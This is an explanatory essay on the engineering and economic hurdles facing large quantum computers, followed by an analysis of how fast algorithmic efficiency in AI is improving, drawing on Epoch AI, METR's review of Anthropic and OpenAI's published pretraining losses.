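Experiments so far can't confirm or refute this, because Palmer's theory and the standard one predict the same results for small machines. The limit applies to ideal qubits, so the extra physical qubits used for error correction don't bring a machine closer to it. The prediction about RSA also depends on the algorithm. Palmer assumes one that needs 2,049 qubits, whereas Gidney's 2025 method needs 1,399 logical qubits. That is still above 1,000, but a better algorithm could bring it below.

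### Bursts of errors

Events that disturb many qubits at once are a better-documented threat. Larger codes help only if errors rarely coincide. If each qubit independently has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given cycle, the chance that ten particular qubits all fail in that cycle is 10⁻³⁰. But if a single event can make all ten fail, they fail together as often as that event occurs.

Google looked for bursts of errors with a repetition code, the quantum version of a majority vote. This code corrects only bit flips or only phase flips, so it needs far fewer qubits than a surface code. At distance 29, it uses 57 qubits, while a surface code uses 1,681. On an older chip, a burst about every ten seconds kept the error rate from falling below one in a million per cycle.

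*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes the same test on a newer 72-qubit chip. The error rate fell 8.4-fold with each increase in code distance up to 11, then more slowly, and levelled off near 10⁻¹⁰. Six large bursts of errors occurred in 20 billion cycles, or five and a half hours, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits.

The earlier bursts came from natural radiation. A particle that hits the chip sends vibrations through it, which break up pairs of electrons in the superconductor. The resulting loose particles, called quasiparticles, cross a junction inside each qubit and drain its energy. *Resisting high-energy impact events through gap-engineering in superconducting qubit arrays* (Atalaya, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy in which the junction is built from superconductors with different energy gaps, creating a barrier to the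 quasiparticles.

Radiation still causes bursts of errors on the newer chips. *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, 2025) traced these bursts to shifts in the qubits' frequencies, which cause phase errors. *Correlated Error Bursts and QEC* (Roberts, Kurilovich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shifts last about a millisecond, or some 900 cycles. An extra pulse that reverses the drift halfway through removes most of the phase errors and leaves a burst of about 50 microseconds. Google's next ideas include traps for the vibrations and quasiparticles that radiation produces.

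The number of bursts will probably grow with the size of the machine. At the rate Google observed per qubit, a machine with 900,000 qubits would have nearly four bursts a second, or more than two million in a week, and would have to survive almost all of them. A burst would hit a logical qubit of distance 25, with 1,249 physical qubits, about every three minutes.

Error bursts may be tolerable if they are weak. According to calculations in *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024), a machine hit by one burst a minute, each raising the error rate to 15 times its usual 0.1%, would need less than twice as many qubits as it would without bursts. Stronger or longer bursts could require many more. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Radiation Bursts Reveal Limits of Gap Engineering* reports that a chip stays warm for about 6 milliseconds after a burst, and recommends larger gap differences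 and better cooling.

*Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits* (Binney, Pinckney and colleagues, 2026) attributes these errors to vibrations from the refrigerator as well as radiation, and shows how to tell the two causes apart by the errors' timing and location. If engineers can protect only some of the qubits, which ones they choose matters. Kim (2026), in *Circuit-aware protection against burst errors in lattice surgery*, simulated an operation between logical qubits. Protecting the check qubits most important to the operation reduced the extra risk from bursts by 38% at code distance 9, but showed no clear benefit at distance 13.

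This shows that an error floor can appear at code distances nobody has yet tested with a surface code. It does not support Kalai's conjecture, from which he explicitly excludes cosmic rays.

### Wires, lasers, clocks and links

**Wiring and heat.** Superconducting qubits work at around 20 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, where a large refrigerator can remove only about 30 millionths of a watt of heat. If each qubit needs two cables, 100,000 qubits need 200,000 cables, and each cable can let in no more than 0.15 billionths of a watt. Engineers can spread the qubits over many refrigerators, which requires links between them, or let several qubits share a cable, which can slow the machine down.

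**Laser power and lost atoms.** Neutral atoms need no such cables, but trapping them takes laser power. At one milliwatt per trap, 100,000 traps need 100 watts of light at the atoms, and the laser has to produce more because the optics waste some of it. If each atom stays trapped for 20 minutes on average, an array of 26,000 atoms loses about 22 every second, or 19 million in a ten-day calculation. The machine has to replace them without disturbing the atoms around them.

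**Clock speed.** In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) distinguish fast-clock machines, such as superconducting ones, from slow-clock machines made of atoms or ions. Their attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key uses 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that do the work of an AND gate. If the gates run one after another at 10 microseconds each, 70 million take about 12 minutes. A machine a thousand times slower would take about eight days.

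**Decoding.** A fast clock leaves the decoder little time to work out which errors occurred. Google's decoder kept up with a 1.1-microsecond cycle for a million cycles at distance 5, returning each answer about 63 microseconds after the last measurement. The faster decoding was less accurate, with a logical error rate of 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% for a neural network that took 24 microseconds per cycle. A distance-27 code produces 30 times as many check results per cycle as a distance-5 code.

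Even a slightly slow decoder would be disastrous, because some operations have to wait for it and new data piles up during the wait. If decoding takes 10% longer than the cycles that produce the data, each wait is 10% longer than the one before. After a hundred such operations, the wait has grown nearly 14,000-fold.

**Links between modules.** A machine too large for one refrigerator or vacuum chamber needs links that entangle qubits in different modules. Joining two surface-code qubits of distance 25 takes about 25 entangled pairs per cycle for 25 cycles, or 625 pairs in total. To keep up with a one-microsecond cycle, the link has to supply 25 million pairs a second. Good laboratory links between ions had reached roughly 250 pairs a second by 2024, and at that rate joining the two qubits would take 2.5 seconds.

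These numbers describe obstacles of cost and design. Better engineering could remove any of them, but removing one can make another worse. For example, slower machines give the decoder more time, but their calculations take longer, so they have to replace more atoms.

### What a large machine would have to earn

Public subsidies give an idea of the sums involved. In 2024 the Australian and Queensland governments committed A$940 million (about US$620 million) to PsiQuantum, a Californian company that planned to build a large photonic quantum computer in Brisbane. The governments were acting as investors and lenders, so the machine may cost more or less than that.

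Suppose a machine with a million physical qubits costs $1 billion and lasts five years. Its owner would have to earn about $550,000 a day to recover the purchase price, before paying for staff, repairs or electricity. At that rate, breaking one RSA-2048 key in a week would cost $3.8 million, and breaking an elliptic-curve key in ten minutes would cost $3,800.

Electricity would probably be a smaller expense. If a refrigerator draws 25 kilowatts and holds 1,000 qubits, a million qubits would need 25 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $22 million a year, about a tenth of the yearly cost of the machine. Fitting 10,000 qubits into each refrigerator would cut that to $2.2 million.

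Intelligence agencies might pay $3.8 million for an important key. Dormant bitcoins are another possible source of income. About 1.7 million bitcoins are protected by an old method that a quantum computer could break, and many of their owners have lost the keys or abandoned the coins. Babbush and colleagues value such dormant coins at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and suggest that governments could license their recovery, as they do for sunken treasure.

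Both markets would shrink over time. Nobody can recover the same coins twice, and people are already moving to encryption that quantum computers are not known to break. To last, a quantum computing business would need customers who want other things computed.

### When a quadratic speed-up pays

Grover's algorithm, a quantum method, can search N possibilities in roughly √N steps, a quadratic speed-up that applies to a huge range of problems. Dyakonov wrote in *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012) that error correction made such algorithms obsolete. Aaronson called this mistaken, because the slowdown from error correction grows far more slowly with problem size than the speed-up does. He is right about sufficiently large problems, but those may take longer to solve than anyone is willing to wait.

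Suppose an ordinary processor checks one possibility per microsecond. The quantum computer needs 1,000 Toffoli gates for the same check, and each gate takes 10 microseconds, so a check takes 10 milliseconds. The two machines break even at 100 million possibilities, where the ordinary processor makes 100 million checks, the quantum computer makes 10,000, and both take 100 seconds.

A company with a valuable problem would use more than one processor. If P processors share the search, the break-even time is

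T = P · q² / c,

where q is the time of a quantum check and c is the time of an ordinary one. With a million processors, it rises from 100 seconds to 3.2 years. Because q is squared, a quantum computer with a clock a thousand times slower breaks even a million times later. The table also shows a quartic speed-up, which reduces N steps to the fourth root of N.

| Ordinary processors | Quadratic, fast clock | Quadratic, slow clock | Quartic, fast clock | Quartic, slow clock |
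|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 3.2 years | 0.2 seconds | 36 minutes |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 32,000 years | 5 seconds | 13 hours |
| 1 million | 3.2 years | 3.2 million years | 22 seconds | 2.5 days |

A hundred quantum computers complete a Grover search only ten times as fast as one, while a hundred ordinary processors search a hundred times as fast as one. Faster gates would help more, since making them ten times as fast would cut the 3.2 years to 12 days. Bitcoin mining is a search of this kind, and Babbush and colleagues consider it safe from Grover's algorithm.

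### A short list of uses

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves out quadratic speed-ups for this reason. It collects problems where good evidence points to a larger advantage over the best known classical method. The collection is selective and has only about two dozen entries, although several contributors work for companies that build quantum computers.

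For about half the entries, researchers can already generate specific cases that a quantum computer should solve faster. Seven of these entries are related to factoring, including discrete logarithms, the basis of elliptic-curve encryption. Three others involve finding a pattern hidden in noisy data, such as communities in a complicated network. Another concerns how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system.

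Calculating the lowest energy of a molecule or material is one of the most widely advertised uses of quantum computers, but it is among the less mature. Quantum algorithms for it exist, but researchers still have to identify families of cases that are hard for ordinary computers and suitable for quantum ones. They then have to find cases whose answers would help a chemist.

Some large quantum speed-ups disappear when the time needed to load the data and read out the answer is included. Quantum algorithms can solve certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster than classical algorithms, but only if the machine can load the data very quickly. For arbitrary data, loading a billion numbers takes about a billion steps, which may cancel the advantage. Reading out a long answer can also cancel it.

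Better classical methods can also remove apparent quantum advantages. Kammerlander and colleagues call the classical records "moving targets". In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student, eliminated an apparent exponential quantum advantage by finding a classical algorithm for recommending products. Ordinary computers caught up with IBM's 70-qubit calculation within weeks. Kalai expects AI to help find more such classical methods.

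Even factoring is on the list of problems where quantum computers would have a large advantage only because nobody knows a fast classical method. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored with the best known classical method has 829 bits, and factoring it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. Nobody has proved that a much faster classical method is impossible. The list can also grow, since researchers find new quantum algorithms every year.

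### Results that would decide the disputes

| Dispute | Decisive result |
|---|---|
| Does entanglement bring correlated noise, as Kalai expects? | In his three-qubit test, noise scrambles both outer qubits at close to the rate for a direct link, or far less often. A distance-15 surface code with steadily falling errors would also count heavily against him. |
| Can anyone control the state of a large machine? | A long calculation on 100 or more logical qubits gives answers that people can check. |
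| Does quantum theory cap useful qubits, as Palmer proposes? | Shor's algorithm keeps its advantage, or loses it, on more than 1,000 nearly perfect qubits. A failure at 200 to 400 would be an early sign in his favour. |
| Will bursts set a lasting floor? | A large surface code runs for months with an error rate below 10⁻¹², or levels off above it. At Google's speed, 10¹² cycles take 13 days. |
| Can modules work as one machine? | Operations between modules are as fast and reliable as operations within one. |
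| Will the machines pay for themselves? | Customers without a subsidy pay the full cost of repeated calculations. |
| Are there enough uses beyond codebreaking? | A quantum computer solves a problem that chemists care about, experiments confirm the answer, and classical methods fail to match it for several years. |

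## Is algorithmic progress in AI slowing or speeding up?

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that its models had begun to improve much faster, and an outside review found the same at Anthropic. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. AI companies seldom disclose how much computing they use, so outsiders have to infer algorithmic efficiency from finished models. Their estimates of its annual growth range from threefold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

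### How researchers infer efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix the task and the hardware and see how much faster people can complete the task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, making training 33 times as fast. Over roughly two years, the time halved about once every five months.

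The volunteers tuned everything to one small model, so their tricks may help less in a large one. Nobody holds such contests with the largest models, because every attempt would be very expensive. Researchers instead compare models that companies have already released. Two models rarely have the same score, so researchers fit a curve that relates performance to computing and use it to estimate how much computing the older methods would have needed to match the newer model.

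### Why steady gains can look like a slowdown

The usual curve describes pretraining loss. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11. Loss tends to follow a scaling law:

L = E + k · C^(−α)

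- L is the pretraining loss.
- E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is. Nobody knows its value for real text.
- C is effective compute, which grows when a company uses more computing or better algorithms.
- k and α (alpha) are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs.

The table shows an invented case in which the loss starts at 1, E is 0.5, α is 0.1 and effective compute grows tenfold every year.

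| Year | Effective compute | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | |
| 1 | 10 | 0.897 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.815 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.751 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.699 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.658 | 0.041 |

The loss falls only 40% as much in the fifth year as in the first, although effective compute grows just as fast. Smaller improvements in loss therefore don't by themselves show that researchers are running out of ideas. For the loss to keep falling by 0.103 a year, effective compute would have to grow 20-fold in the second year and 74-fold in the third.

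The loss also can't show how much of the growth in effective compute came from better algorithms and how much from more computing.

### Four estimates of the yearly gain

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, has the longest record. It fitted a scaling law to language models from 2012 to 2023, with extra terms that let efficiency improve over time, and found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the data end before companies began training models to reason step by step.

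Ho and colleagues later replaced loss with an overall capability score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they put models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. A capability score also reflects improvements in the training after pretraining, which the earlier study left out.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines the cost of running models rather than training them. The price of a given level of performance fell faster than algorithms improved, because chips also got cheaper and companies cut their profit margins. After adjusting for both, the paper estimates that algorithms improved about threefold a year.

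The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper identifies the first model to reach a given level of capability, then tracks the successive models that reached it with less computing. Between 2023 and 2025, the computing needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

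| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Computing to reach a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Computing to reach a given capability score | about sixfold | 4.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Cost of running a model of given performance | about threefold | 7.6 months |
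| MIRI, 2025 | Computing to catch up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

A company can catch up with an existing model much faster than the best methods improve. Suppose a company in a hurry spends 10²⁶ operations on a model that the best methods could have produced with 10²⁵. A year later, a rival matches it with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The rival needed a fortieth of the computing, but the best methods improved only fourfold.

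A commenter on the same post at LessWrong, a discussion site, argued that this had happened with two models in the data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computing power. The commenter expected the result without them to resemble earlier estimates. The author replied that gains were still 16- to 26-fold a year at several capability levels that include neither model. The objection weakens the case for 60-fold but doesn't bring the estimate down to threefold.

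The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon a smaller company could copy today's best model. The threefold and sixfold estimates are closer to the rate at which the best methods improve. The difference between these two estimates is weak evidence of a speed-up, because they cover different kinds of training as well as different years.

### The speed-up that began in 2024

Using the same measure across years gives better evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' results on many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The length of tasks models can complete on METR's tests also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

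Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the idea more carefully. For each of four measures, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and used each to predict the scores of later models, mainly those released in the next six months. They then added another model to the early data and repeated the process. A curve that fits old data well only because it has many adjustable parts usually predicts new data badly.

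Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's task lengths on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Using one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not identify a single growth rate.

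Only two of the eight curves could have shown a slowdown, because the formulas for the other six allow only steady or accelerating progress. The best-performing curve, a pair of straight lines, was one of those two, so the choice of curves alone did not determine the result.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests whether a model can write working code for an unusual machine-learning problem in five attempts, without outside tools. Companies had not focused their training on these conditions. The data also covered only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

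All these scores measure capability, and companies can raise capability by spending more on computing. Reasoning models also use more computing when they answer, which estimates of training efficiency exclude. The acceleration after 2024 therefore does not prove that algorithmic efficiency accelerated by the same amount.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later training that turns it into a product. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model that began solving important open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

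METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Under the scaling law, the decline would have slowed if effective compute had grown at a steady rate. So if the law holds, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen more than sevenfold, whatever the values of E and α.

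Research alone is unlikely to explain that, because a company whose effective compute had been doubling every year would have to start multiplying it by more than 128 every year. More likely, the earlier period understates what OpenAI could do. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but GPT-4.5, released between them, had a clearly lower loss because it was larger. OpenAI knew how to reach a lower loss but went on to release models with a higher one, presumably because they were cheaper to run. Better algorithms can make a model cheaper without lowering its loss.

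The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the starting point. The loss fell by 0.024 a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to about 0.90 at the end of 2025. If the 0.76 model dates from about October 2026, the loss then fell by 0.17 a year, seven times as fast. Starting the second period from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 instead cuts the ratio to between four and five.

Other doubts concern the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it kept out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a piece of code has a total loss of 225. Its loss per token is 0.90 if it is cut into 250 tokens, but 0.98 if it is cut into 230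 longer ones. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the 2026 fall in loss look more unusual than it was. It could not have caused that fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set makes each figure less certain, but every model predicts the same code and the fall continued over several models, so systematic bias is a greater risk than random error. For example, newer models might have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's.

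A result from Microsoft counts against that explanation. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same code with the same tokenizer, close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train its model on OpenAI's private code. A single model can't confirm the whole curve, but this result suggests that losses near 0.8 reflect a real improvement in pretraining.

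### Progress that the loss does not show

Much of the progress before 2026 came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). ITHome's *Anthropic responds to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

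| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

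OpenAI's models kept improving in 2025 even though their pretraining loss barely fell, because researchers had found another way to improve them. Pretraining loss alone was therefore a poor measure of progress. Chipmakers similarly began a new wave of improvement when an old one leveled off. In 2026 pretraining also improved quickly, so the two sources of progress now add to each other.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. If outsiders think a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 5 × 10²⁵, they underestimate its efficiency fourfold. Kaplan is describing his own company's work, but his figures make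 it harder to attribute Anthropic's recent progress to ever larger training runs.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR had already spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic to check this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

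METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

The figure depends on which models the analysis includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier because METR added new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders who can test only released models would see less of the acceleration, or see it later.

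When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. By Epoch AI's measure, progress across the industry had already sped up by the start of that earlier period, but METR warns that progress during this baseline period may still have been unusually slow.

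METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute that grows at the same rate as before can explain why models keep improving, but not why they improve twice as fast. METR had access to Anthropic's own figures on training compute, so it did not have to rely on the outside estimates that Kaplan considers too high.

If computing contributed the same amount as before, everything else must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. For example, if growth in computing had produced half of the earlier yearly gain, the other half would have to become 2.8 times as large to raise the total to 1.9 times its old level. That half includes better data and better training tasks as well as new algorithms.

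Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

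METR's reviewers do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected much acceleration. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses, with large uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and that other causes played a bigger part in late 2025. Most of the help comes from AI assisting researchers rather than doing research alone. OpenAI's Pachocki explains his company's acceleration differently, attributing the fall in pretraining loss mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, although AI has helped design the most recent models. The companies may differ, but METR also studied a different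 measure, test scores rather than pretraining loss.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less, because some steps would take as long as before. These probably include experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

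Faster progress need not mean higher research productivity, as the polls also illustrate. If the staff really did the work of 12 times as many people and the models improved only twice as fast, progress per unit of labour fell to about a sixth of its previous level. The true increase in research input was probably much smaller, and a full count would also include computing for experiments. But if the input at least doubled, Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with the view that each step requires more research input than the last.

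The NanoGPT speedrun provides a small test of what AI can do without human help. From interviews with volunteers, METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of their work would gain about 4%. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no gain that METR could distinguish from random variation. Anthropic's newest internal models are stronger than any of these, so the test is better evidence about early 2026 than about the end of the year.

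METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing would stop progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

### Do the tests exaggerate progress?

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks that a computer can mark automatically, especially programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, because training needs a clear signal of success. METR warns that its index may therefore overstate the models' general improvement. Pretraining loss avoids this problem, since reinforcement learning hardly affects it, but it measures how well a model predicts the next token rather than how well it does tasks people pay for.

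Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that ordinary work shows much slower progress. He uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI to measure the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than expected from extrapolating METR's measurements. Unlike a test, real work has unclear goals and no automatic way to check whether the result is right.

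Naam's evidence weakens forecasts that extend test results to whole jobs more than it weakens the finding that algorithms are improving faster. Models could be improving faster and faster on both test tasks and messy real ones while still performing far worse on the messy ones. Four months of data from one company can't show whether progress on real tasks is speeding up, because there is no comparable earlier period.

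## What could bound algorithmic progress in AI

METR saw no shortage that would stop progress at Anthropic within a year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published review. Outsiders must therefore look for limits in public experiments. New methods may help only in ever larger training runs, and pretraining may be approaching the irreducible loss. Researchers may also be running out of easy improvements, or experiments may need more computing than companies have. None of these is a physical limit like Landauer's, and even the low end of Davidson and colleagues' guess about software allows a billionfold gain.

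### Methods that need ever larger training runs

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language model training was about 22,000 times as efficient in 2023 as in 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

Ablations are experiments in which researchers remove one improvement from a model and measure how much more computing it then needs to reach the same loss. In one set of ablations on a small Transformer, most single improvements, such as a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters), made training less than twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, gave a 21.7-fold increase, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

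Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, improved efficiency perhaps twofold, better tokenizers 1.7-fold and better data at most threefold. Altogether, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, far short of 22,000-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But the gap between a modern Transformer and one without most of the post-2017 improvements was almost the same at every size.

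In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with growing computing budgets to use most of the increase for larger models rather than more training text. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's group tested but diverge in larger runs, so switching to the newer rule mattered more in those runs.

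Extended to the training runs of 2023, these results explain a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Everything else | about 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the doublings, and both help much less when computing power is limited. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may have come from rising spending on computing. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one doubles each time training runs become ten times as large. The computing used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so measured efficiency would rise by 53% a year even without new inventions.

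The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions concern runs of 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which rule many developers followed before 2022, and their total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested too few inventions. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists methods from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the ablations left out, including mixtures of hundreds of small experts, a more compact way to store text the model has already processed, and a newer optimizer based on one called Muon. The comment was a reply to a post that put the gain from improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding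 the Transformer, at perhaps tenfold. The list is a good reason not to apply that figure to the newest models, but it is a weaker objection to Gundlach and colleagues, who set out to explain progress only up to 2023.

A separate experiment supports the claim that progress has been slow at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year, and trained models on the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Newer recipes alone raised it by only 24% a year.

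Those figures aren't directly comparable with the threefold yearly gain other researchers estimate, because Patel and Han scored their models on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. They also used only public recipes and text, and the leading companies presumably have better ones. Still, anyone who expects AI researchers to keep making rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips has to explain why small models improved so slowly.

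The strongest evidence against these limits is Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR does not attribute to faster growth in training compute. The ablations didn't cover reinforcement learning or better data, which may depend less on the size of the pretraining run.

### The irreducible loss

Even with unlimited computing power, a model can't predict text perfectly. A programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason, and no model can reliably predict which. In the scaling law L = E + k · C^(−α), the irreducible loss, E, represents this unpredictability.

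Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, rearranges the law to show what a given loss costs. The effective compute needed is proportional to (L − E)^(−1/α), so lowering the loss from L₁ to L₂ multiplies it by

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α).

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for its 2026 model. The effective compute this took depends on E, the part of the loss that better models can't remove. If E is 0.6, the removable loss fell from 0.31 to 0.16, a factor of 1.94. If the scaling exponent α is 0.15, that took about 80 times as much effective compute (1.94 to the power 1/α, or 6.67). If E is instead 0.4, the removable loss fell from 0.51 to 0.36, which took only ten times as much.

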